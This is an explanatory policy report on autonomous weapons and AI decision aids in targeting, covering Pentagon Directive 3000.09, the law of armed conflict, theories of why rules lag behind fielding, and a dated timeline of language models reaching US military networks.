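# Autonomous weapons policy and the pace of military AI adoption

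## Autonomous weapons, AI decision aids and the law that applies to them

An autonomous weapon can, once switched on, select a target and attack it without a further command from anyone. Armed forces have had a few such weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles or to hunt enemy radars. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have expanded what these weapons might do. They have also given commanders a separate kind of tool, software that sifts intelligence, proposes targets and drafts plans of attack while a person formally makes the decision. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but the debate over targeting software is much more recent. Critics fear that armed forces are adopting both faster than governments can agree on rules or enforce them. Assessing that concern requires clear definitions, because officials, companies and journalists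 often use the same words for different things.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

States have never agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes, and the American one is the usual point of reference. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it "can select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. The department (commonly called the Pentagon and, since September 2025, also the Department of War) first issued the directive in 2012. The 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", which did not change the meaning because, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the glossary defines an operator as a person. In 2026 President Trump ordered another update, due by early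 September of that year, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The test for an autonomous weapon is whether the machine both selects the target and engages it. The machine's sophistication does not matter, and neither does autonomy in other tasks, such as navigation. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone several decades old. In its autonomous mode, the Harpy can circle over an area for up to nine hours, and it dives on the source of any radio emission that matches its stored library of enemy radars. It does not need machine learning to do this, and its maker openly describes it as an autonomous weapon.

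A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Its software can track objects, point out possible targets, time the shot and steer the missile, provided that a person has chosen what to hit. Most "fire and forget" guided missiles fall into this category. The term "specific target group" is hard to apply. Under the directive, it covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 analysis, shows how quickly that distinction can become unclear. A brigade might send a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, only for the tanks to have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation,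 it is unclear whether a person or the swarm selected those targets.

Remotely piloted drones are a separate category. An operator on the ground actively controls the aircraft and ordinarily also chooses the target and fires. But an aircraft with no pilot on board may or may not be autonomous, and the same aircraft can operate in more than one way. The American arms company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that could by some measures carry out a whole attack by itself. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator must still make the final decision on each engagement, so armed forces reportedly use a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if its designers intend it to act autonomously in any mode, even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode. Two drones with identical airframes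 can therefore be classified differently, with no visible difference between them.

A decision aid, or AI decision-support system, is software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions for a person who makes the formal decision. It may propose targets, but it does not fire at them. American commanders rely heavily on this distinction. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, they separate AI that supports the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to destroying it, from AI that controls it. The distinction affects policy because Directive 3000.09 exempts systems that are not weapon systems. Whether a decision aid could still legally count as a weapon is disputed.

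### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses different terms, which describe the human's role. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody supervises the engagement after activation. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous categories. The match is imperfect because the Pentagon treats operator-supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon, even though an operator can stop them.

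The US directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. The appropriate level of judgment varies with the weapon and the setting, and the US government has defended that flexibility as deliberate. Judgment is also a less strict standard than control. The Congressional Research Service explains it as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which a commander can have without steering the weapon or approving each shot.

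Even senior officers have misunderstood this policy. CSIS quotes an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who believed in 2021 that policy obliged the army to keep a person in the decision cycle, and a four-star general who thought much the same about lethal force. Allen writes of the colonel, "He is simply wrong." In 2026 a defence official still assured NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop, a phrase that appears nowhere in the directive. Such an assurance may well describe current practice accurately, but the Pentagon can change that practice without breaking its own rule.

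### One target through the targeting cycle

Armed forces handle targets in a cycle. They find a possible target, check it, approve it, strike it and assess the result. For example, an army might be looking for a truck-mounted missile launcher that the enemy has parked beside a warehouse on the edge of a town.

To find a launcher, analysts used to go through satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted signals by eye and ear. A decision aid can scan thousands of images, flag a shape that resembles a launcher and put it near the top of a list. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military, combines intelligence in this way. At this stage the software has only produced a candidate, so removing the analyst would leave the list unread and would not create an autonomous weapon.

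Checking is slower, because an analyst must establish whether the shape is a launcher, a crane or a decoy, whether it is still there, and who is inside the warehouse. A decision aid can retrieve records and compare old images with new ones, but its answer will be no better than the records. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes a warning, set in bold type in the American Joint Chiefs of Staff's 230-page manual on target development, that careless work can have "negative strategic repercussions". If the army lets the software's own match replace the analyst's check, the system is still a decision aid because a commander must approve the strike, but the commander is then approving a target that no person has verified.

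At the approval stage, a lawyer advises, planners choose a munition (a task called weaponeering) and the commander decides. Software is now used at this stage too. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that planners used to ask for one way of destroying a given object, and now ask which objects to attack, with what, and in what order. Clark thinks the older process had built-in checks because it involved many planners with different expertise, whereas an AI system's reasoning is almost impossible to follow.

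Removing the commander's approval can also change the system's legal category. If the army sends the software's recommendations directly to a launcher or an armed drone, the combined system selects and engages targets without an operator. That makes it an autonomous weapon system, even if the recommending software is unchanged.

The strike itself can be semi-autonomous or autonomous. A missile that steers itself to the launcher the commander picked is semi-autonomous. A drone that circles over the town to attack any launcher it recognises is autonomous, because the operator has chosen only an area and a type of object, and the drone selects the target. The same distinction applies after the strike, when software can compare before-and-after images and recommend a second shot. Firing again at the same launcher arguably rests on the commander's original selection, but firing at another launcher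 that nobody had chosen does not.

According to a Global Security Review commentary on the use of AI in war, humans still do their part in this sequence, with software sorting and ranking, analysts verifying, lawyers reviewing and commanders deciding. That is a fair account of the procedure, but it doesn't cover how long each person spends on a target or how often they overrule the machine. The procedure is also changing. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report on a new American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 and has not published. A human operator starts every action under the older rules, but under the new doctrine AI would start some steps with human supervision. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets. That can be true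 even if AI starts some steps, which is why lawyers who spoke to CNN framed the issue as when, and how often, a person has to be involved.

### The law of armed conflict

National policies use different phrases for the human role. A writer for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and finds that the allied formulas share "one legal substrate", the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Its rules on attacks appear most fully in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The protocol does not mention autonomy, but its rules apply to an attack whatever technology the attacker uses.

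*Distinction* (Articles 48, 51 and 52) requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The launcher is a military objective, but the warehouse is one only if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage.

*Proportionality* (Article 51(5)(b), repeated in Article 57) forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule gives no ratio, so a commander has to weigh the people in the warehouse against the value of the launcher, using the information available at the time.

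*Precautions in attack* (Article 57) require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. A commander who relies on a decision aid still has these duties, and the duty to cancel or suspend is hard to perform with a weapon that nobody can recall.

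Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this *weapons review* itself and need not publish the result.

Several major military powers have never joined the protocol. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but did not ratify it, and India, Israel and Turkey did not sign. China, Russia, Ukraine, Britain and France are parties. Customary law, which binds states without a treaty, still requires non-parties to observe distinction, proportionality and precautions, although governments dispute some details. Lawyers disagree on whether it also requires the weapons reviews in Article 36. The United States conducts such reviews under its own policy. The Department of Defense requires a legal review of autonomous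 and semi-autonomous weapons in addition to approval by senior officials.

### Three speeds, and three things a rule can be

The claim that military AI is outrunning its rules involves three speeds: how fast companies and laboratories release more capable systems (civilian capability), how fast forces receive those systems for real operations (military fielding), and how fast governments adopt policies, laws and treaties (rule-making). The Pentagon's definition of fielding excludes testing, exercises and experiments. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date six months after it is adopted. The Pentagon took just over ten years to revise Directive 3000.09 for the first time.

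*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new American command for drones and robotic weapons should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, a year after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it. The deadline is strong evidence of intent and bureaucratic haste, but it is not evidence of deployment, and it does not establish which weapons the command will have or how autonomous they will be.

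A rule can exist without being applied, and outsiders cannot always check whether officials apply it. Directive 3000.09 is public. The Pentagon also has wider guidelines on responsible AI, but the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, reported in October 2026 that, by officials' own account, the department's AI projects do not always follow them closely (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). As of February, the office that oversees responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026).

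It is hard for the public to check how the revised directive is applied. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked which weapons had been reviewed under it, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to answer, and senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report to the congressional defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons, which gives some legislators information that the public does not have.

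## Theories of why rules for new weapons fall behind

The Pentagon took ten years to revise Directive 3000.09. A busy bureaucracy might be the whole explanation, but lawyers, political scientists and historians of technology have argued that rules for new technology tend to come late for reasons that no single official can fix. Others reply that armed forces are also slow to adopt new technology, which would give rule-makers time. These theories can explain why a lag is likely, but showing that one exists takes dates and records. To be worth much, each theory must also specify an observation that would count against it.

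### Slow law and late evidence of harm

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" for cases where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). Marchant, Allenby and Herkert explain the problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Computing power grows exponentially, while lawmakers write statutes for the technology that exists at the time. Legislatures, agencies and courts have also become slower in recent decades. In one of Marchant's examples, the US Congress tied clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard without allowing for changes to it, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to upgrade the standard periodically.

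The argument fits detailed rules better than general ones. The duty to distinguish civilians from combatants does not refer to any particular technology, so it does not become outdated as the ozone provision did, and Marchant's own list of remedies includes regulation by principle. However, the test standards and procedures that officials use to apply a principle can become outdated. The theory also compares rules with technology in general, and rapid progress in the laboratory does not by itself give soldiers new equipment.

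The first version of Directive 3000.09 may have arrived before the weapons it governs, which would be evidence against the pacing problem. The directive requires a special review by senior officials for some autonomous weapons. In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon issued it, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed that review (Breaking Defense, 2023).

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, had a different explanation for late rules, which he called the "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social effects. By the time the effects are apparent, the technology is often too deeply embedded in society and the economy for anyone to control it easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, says nobody can predict the effects early because young technologies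 keep changing, and because their effects emerge only as people build, deploy and use them on a large scale.

A decision aid for targeting could follow this course. Before an army uses it, nobody knows how often a tired analyst will approve a target that the software has misidentified. Five years later, the army may have trained its officers on the software, reorganised its planning staff and signed long contracts. If the error rate then proves high, the government has to disrupt a whole headquarters to correct it.

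Collingridge's dilemma complicates attempts to solve the pacing problem by writing rules faster, because officials would write the earliest rules when they know least. Marchant's suggestions of sunset clauses and mandatory periodic reviews partly address this, since they let lawmakers act early and correct the rules later. The dilemma is also weaker where people can foresee the harm or change the product cheaply. People could predict before any weapon was deployed that a machine might mistake a farmer for a soldier, and a company can in principle correct every copy of a program within days. Evidence against the dilemma would include a government quickly and cheaply reforming a targeting system on which its forces already depended, or rules written before deployment that turned out to address the right harms.

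### Fielding early as a game between two states

Competition between states could delay rules even if officials understood the technology perfectly. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that when no authority can make and enforce international law, many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, whatever its intentions. He cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built one, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, both would have wasted a good deal of money. The memorandum therefore favoured building, and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

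The same reasoning applies to autonomous weapons. Suppose two states each choose between fielding a weapon early and waiting for rules. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 3. A state that fields alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 1. If both field, the advantage cancels out and each gets 2. Accidents reduce the payoff of any state that fields the weapon by *c*. Each cell of the table lists the state's payoff first and its rival's second.

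| | Rival waits | Rival fields |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 − *c* |
| **State fields** | 4 − *c*, 1 | 2 − *c*, 2 − *c* |

If the rival waits, the state gets 4 − *c* by fielding and 3 by waiting. If the rival fields, the state gets 2 − *c* by fielding and 1 by waiting. Fielding is better in both cases when *c* is below 1, so the state does not need to guess what its rival will do. Both states then field and each gets 2 − *c*, although each would get 3 if both waited, which is the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When *c* is above 1, waiting is better whatever the rival does, and both states wait without needing a treaty.

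The outcome depends on *c*, the harm to the state that fields the weapon, not the total harm. Suppose accidents do harm worth 3, but four-fifths of it falls on civilians in another country. The fielding state bears only 0.6, so it fields the weapon. If it bore all 3, it would wait. When both states field the weapon, each gets 1.4, and people who had no part in either decision bear harm worth 4.8.

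These numbers are invented, and real governments choose among many degrees of autonomy rather than two options. Still, there is evidence on how armed forces treat accidents. Scharre (2021) notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and describes this as business as usual. Managers may not know *c* either. Under schedule pressure, the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

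Scharre points out, however, that armed forces want weapons they can trust and control. A drone that might attack its own operators could have a *c* well above 1. In the game, armed forces therefore have a stronger reason to fix faults that endanger their own troops than faults that endanger distant civilians.

Jervis observes that taking advantage of the other side is the only rational choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, but not in one repeated indefinitely. Suppose each state waits until it discovers that its rival has fielded the weapon, then fields its own permanently. A state that fields first gains 1 − *c* in each round until it is discovered and loses 1 + *c* in every later round. If discovery takes one round, waiting is at least as good as fielding first when the state values each round at least (1 − *c*)/2 times as much as the one before. That threshold is 0.2 when *c* is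 0.6, and it rises to about 0.72 if a state can hide what it has done for five rounds.

Autonomous weapons may be easy to hide. Horowitz remarked in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that a remotely piloted Reaper drone and an autonomous version would differ only in software. That makes inspection harder than it was for missiles or warships. Jervis thought inspection most useful where each side would cooperate if it expected the other to, a situation that political scientists call a Stag Hunt. The weapons game becomes a Stag Hunt if fielding alone brings less than 3, perhaps because allies object or because the lead is short-lived. Each side would then field the weapons only out of fear that its rival will, and credible reassurance could prevent that.

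The security dilemma would not be the explanation if states fielded these weapons at the same pace whether or not their rivals did, because companies offered them cheaply or a current war required them. A state that held back for years while its rival gained an advantage, even though it had little to lose from accidents, would also be hard to reconcile with this theory.

Scharre accepts the security dilemma but rejects the popular label "AI arms race". Under a definition proposed by the political scientist Michael Wallace in 1979, competing states are in an arms race only if their military spending grows by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a normal rate of 4 to 5 per cent. Scharre cites an estimate that American military research on AI received $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview published by Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre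 put the share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of an "adoption competition". Rapid growth in both American and Chinese military budgets, each driven by the other, would count against Scharre's view.

Budget share is a weak measure of a technology whose development is mostly funded by private companies, as Scharre partly concedes. The stronger point is that the label may lead officials to believe they are in a race and cut their tests short. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned AI. In the game, this amounts to assuming a low value of *c*. Hegseth may be right, but a rival who hears this has another reason not to wait.

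### The veto and the secret record

Even if two rivals were willing to wait for rules, states would still have to agree on them. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, works by consensus, so any one party can block an agreement, and the text can go no further than the least willing government will accept. Consensus may fail even when every government is likely to accept a text. If 100 governments each had a 99 per cent chance of accepting it, and decided independently, the chance that all would accept it is about 37 per cent. In practice, governments do not decide independently, because they follow allies and trade concessions. But a state that expects to lead in autonomous weapons has a motive to use its veto or prolong the talks, because delay preserves its lead.

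Scharre draws a contrast with stock markets, where high-speed automated trading has contributed to sudden "flash crashes". A financial regulator can require every trader to accept "circuit breakers" that halt trading, but no regulator can impose similar limits on states.

The veto explains less than it appears to, because it applies in only one forum. Governments that want a treaty can negotiate one elsewhere, as they did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997, though a treaty does not bind states that stay out. No foreign government could have vetoed the revision of Directive 3000.09 either. If national rules lag as far behind as international ones, the consensus requirement cannot be the main cause. It would be even more direct evidence against the theory if a consensus body quickly reached a strict, binding agreement against the interests of a leading military power.

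Secrecy could cause delay at an earlier stage by keeping evidence of failure from the people who write the rules. When a V-22 crashed with 19 people on board, the accident was hard to hide, and government auditors later established how many tests the programme had skipped. If a decision aid proposes the wrong building as a target, the only record may be an entry in a classified log. Secrecy would then prolong the period of ignorance that Collingridge described, while the army kept building its routines around the software. Outsiders may learn very little, since the Pentagon refuses to say even which weapons it has reviewed.

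But many of the people who write military rules work for the armed forces and have access to such logs. Secrecy explains the ignorance of diplomats and the public better than it explains delay inside the Pentagon, and it can hide careful restraint as well as failure. Researchers could test the theory by comparing rule-makers who have access to the logs with those who do not. If officials who had seen repeated failures tightened their rules no faster than those who had not, or if publishing the failures changed nothing, then secrecy was not the obstacle.

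### Why armed forces may be slow as well

Horowitz, a political scientist who later became a Pentagon official, gives reasons to doubt that new weapons reach the field as fast as these theories suppose. According to his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial and organisational demands. The financial demands include the cost of each unit and depend on whether the underlying technology is commercial. The organisational demands depend on how far the innovation disrupts what a force regards as its main task, or threatens the standing of an elite such as fighter pilots. Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but its navy was committed to battleships and at first valued the carrier mainly as a base for spotter planes. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed.

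This theory predicts that militaries will adopt some AI tools faster than others. Horowitz judged that Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video automatically, was easier to adopt than drone swarms because software that sorts video does not threaten any high-status occupation. If that is right, decision aids will spread before autonomous weapons, and the tools that are easiest to adopt will be those that Directive 3000.09 covers least.

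In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) builds on Horowitz's work and lists eight barriers to American adoption, from technical limits and cultural inertia to oversight. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, illustrates them with the army's new physical fitness test, which began development in 2013 and reached its final version in 2025. Steckler suggests that targeting and decision support may be easier to automate than other military work. A total war against an equal opponent would also lower most of the barriers, so rule-makers could lose the time that slow adoption gives them just when they most need it.

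Horowitz tested his theory on 233 terrorist groups, using their age as a sign of how rigid they were, and concluded that rigid groups were less likely to adopt suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response*, object that the test cannot separate the capacity to adopt a tactic from the will to adopt it. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 had formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when more groups may have wanted to use it. When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of incentives, the theory's key variable lost conventional statistical significance in seven of nine models. They do not deny that organisational obstacles matter, and have argued elsewhere that such obstacles slow the spread of drone warfare. Their objection also applies to AI, because an army without drone swarms may be unable to use them or may not want them. If a large, old force wanted swarms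 and reorganised itself around them within a few peacetime years, that would be evidence against Horowitz's theory.

Adoption can also be slow without being careful, because an armed force can spend years on contracts and then skip the tests. Scharre gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight and still took 25 years to get from initial concept to operational deployment.

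Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, question how much militaries stand to gain from adopting AI. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information from the available data. Judgment, which means deciding which outcomes matter and how much, then becomes more valuable, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. Machines do best in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and someone can define the goal in advance. People are still needed for strategy and command, where data are sparse and judgments are difficult. Intelligence and planning fall in between, with plenty of data but difficult judgments, so people have to guide and audit the machine.

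*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021) argues that giving a machine a clear goal but poor data is dangerous, because it will pursue the goal based on bad predictions. An autonomous weapon, for example, might fire on non-combatants or its own side. An enemy also has every reason to make the data worse. Steckler recalls that an AI surveillance camera failed to spot US Marines who posed as trees or hid inside cardboard boxes. The paper also concludes, more broadly, that reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

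Newer AI has weakened only part of this argument. Steckler reports that Maven now includes general-purpose language models, which can attempt loosely defined tasks that once had to go to a person. But a more capable model still lacks information that the enemy has hidden, and Brenner (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* that the data needed to avoid strategic surprise are often unavailable. A more serious weakness in the argument is that militaries can field AI even when its value is limited. For example, a commander may want a faster list of targets even if it is no better than the old one. It would count against Goldfarb and Lindsay if a force with little data and few analysts automated its target selection against a deceptive enemy and made fewer mistakes than before.

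### Rules that speed fielding

Some officials and analysts think that clear rules speed up the fielding of autonomous weapons. Horowitz made this case as a Pentagon official in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of a public discussion. Officials revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023 partly to end confusion inside the department about what the directive allowed. The senior review, held before development and again before fielding, was meant to give commanders confidence that a weapon would work. One commentator told Breaking Defense that the new text gave commanders and project managers "a green light" because they now knew which criteria they had to satisfy. Steckler likewise warns that deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption, since trust will determine how widely forces use AI.

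The claim is plausible, particularly where officers had misread the old policy, but the evidence for it is limited. Much of it comes from people explaining the purpose of a rule, and Horowitz also called the review a "huge bureaucratic lift". Steckler defends testing and oversight but still counts them among the eight barriers. The claim would be doubtful if programmes stalled after the Pentagon clarified its requirements, or if commanders adopted unreviewed systems as readily as reviewed ones.

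Even if this claim is true, it offers limited comfort to people who want rules to protect civilians. A commander's trust in a weapon depends largely on whether it hits its intended targets and spares friendly troops. A review could confirm both and speed the weapon into service without testing how well it recognises a civilian in an unfamiliar town.

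## Dates of civilian release, military fielding and rule-making compared

The pacing problem and the security dilemma both imply that rules will lag behind fielding, while Horowitz's theory implies that fielding will often lag behind invention. The table gives dates to test these predictions. Its rules column includes policies that direct forces to move faster as well as policies that restrain them. Most entries are American because the United States publishes much about its military AI. The table labels contracts, orders and plans because equipment often arrives late or not at all.

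| Date | Civilian AI | Military fielding | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2012 | A neural network, AlexNet, wins an image-recognition contest by a wide margin | | |
| Nov 2012 | | | The Pentagon issues Directive 3000.09 |
| May 2014 | | | States begin UN talks on autonomous weapons |
| Apr 2017 | | The Pentagon starts Project Maven | |
| Dec 2017 | | US analysts use Maven's first software in the Middle East | |
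| Feb 2019 | | | The Pentagon publishes its first AI strategy |
| Feb 2020 | | | The Pentagon adopts ethical principles for AI |
| Nov 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | | |
| Jan 2023 | | | The Pentagon revises Directive 3000.09 |
| Mar 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude | | |
| Aug 2023 | | *Plan:* Replicator is to field thousands of drones in two years | |
| Dec 2023 | Google releases Gemini | | |
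| May 2024 | | *Contract:* Maven Smart System for five commands | |
| Jun 2024 | | The Air Force opens an experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT | |
| Oct 2024 | | | President Biden signs NSM-25, a memorandum on AI in national security |
| Nov 2024 | | *Offer:* Claude for defence agencies on a classified cloud | |
| Mar 2025 | | *Contract:* NATO buys a version of Maven | |
| Aug 2025 | | Replicator's deadline passes with hundreds of drones fielded | |
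| Dec 2025 | | The Pentagon opens its AI portal, GenAI.mil, with Gemini | |
| Jan 2026 | | | Hegseth sets a 30-day target for deploying new models |
| Mar 2026 | | US forces use Maven, with Claude built in, against Iran. *Order:* make Maven a formal programme | |
| May 2026 | | *Agreements:* eight companies to put AI on classified networks | |
| Jun 2026 | | | President Trump's NSPM-11 replaces NSM-25 |
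| Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6 is OpenAI's latest model | ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil | |
| Sep 2026 | | *Plan:* Autonomous Warfare Command | |
| Nov 2026 | | *Order:* deadlines for the new command | |

The intervals below run from calendar month to calendar month.

| Earlier event | Later event | Months |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Maven's first use | 62 |
| Start of Project Maven | Order to make Maven a formal programme | 107 |
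| ChatGPT's public release | NIPRGPT | 19 |
| ChatGPT's public release | GenAI.mil opens | 37 |
| ChatGPT's public release | ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | 45 |
| Gemini's public release | Gemini on GenAI.mil | 24 |
| Claude's public release | Claude offered on a classified cloud | 20 |
| Claude's public release | Maven, with Claude, in use against Iran | 36 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Replicator announced | 129 |
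| Maven's first use | Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | 26 |
| NSM-25 | GenAI.mil opens | 14 |

### Language models on Pentagon networks

GenAI.mil gives Pentagon staff approved versions of commercial AI models. Officials planned it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The public had been using ChatGPT for three years when the portal opened, and Pentagon staff waited almost nine months more for ChatGPT to be added.

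The figure of 45 months overstates how outdated the staff's tools were. It measures the wait for an approved version of the product, but OpenAI kept replacing the model behind that product, so the model staff received was only months old. On 31 August 2026 the portal offered version 5.4 when 5.6 was the latest, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that 5.6 would follow soon.

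The Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, and similar ones to xAI, Google and Anthropic weeks later (Breaking Defense, 2026), so a missing contract does not explain the last part of the wait. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the portal. By June the company expected a launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). The launch came 203 days after the announcement. It followed months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), so at least part of the delay went into checks that a faster schedule would have had to shorten or skip.

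Claude reached classified networks and military operations before most Pentagon staff could use it for routine unclassified work. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would offer it to American defence and intelligence agencies on a cloud accredited for secret data. By March 2026, American forces were widely using the Maven targeting system, which had Claude integrated, in operations against Iran, though Bloomberg (2026) does not specify what Claude itself did. At the end of August, Claude was still not available on GenAI.mil, the platform for Pentagon staff, because Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over permitted uses.

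The Pentagon has since widened its choice of suppliers. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* names eight companies that will deploy AI on the department's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) dates the announcement to May 2026. An agreement to deploy is weaker evidence of fielding than a launch, and the Pentagon did not say when any of the eight would have a model running.

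Launch dates also don't measure how much or how well people use a system. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That is more than half of the intended audience, but someone who logged in once may count as a user. In May the Pentagon reported 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" over five months. If there were 50 million prompts, the average user typed fewer than two a week. The Pentagon also said the portal had cut many tasks from months to days, but it gave no error rates or comparison with staff who did the same work unaided.

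### Orders to shorten the wait

In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth complained that the department could not go on using models that were "months or years old". He told its chief digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wanted officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing, evaluation and certification.

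President Trump issued a similar order in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to speed up their procurement of advanced models, "closing the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what national security staff can use.

ChatGPT's 203-day wait is a poor test of the 30-day target because the Pentagon had to accredit a whole new product, whereas the target is mainly about keeping models current. GPT-5.6 is a better test. On 31 August the public had it and Pentagon staff did not, but whether the Pentagon met the target depends on when OpenAI released the model and when the portal added it. Hegseth ordered monthly internal reports on deployment speed, which could answer the question if the Pentagon published them.

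The Pentagon's thirty-day target is much shorter than the months of security testing that preceded ChatGPT's launch. The Pentagon could still meet it safely if approval of one version covered most of the next, or if testing began before public release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 may help with earlier testing. It lets developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. But that review is meant to find flaws in time for developers to fix them, and a model could pass it without being tried on a military task.

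### Maven and programmes built to order

A Chinese analysis from Fudan University argues that American military AI has moved from separate projects, such as image recognition or the control of unmanned vehicles, to a connected system. The Pentagon is now linking commercial models, cloud computing and operational data on classified networks, which lets it upgrade the whole system continuously. The two approaches have different timelines, and Maven has been developed under both.

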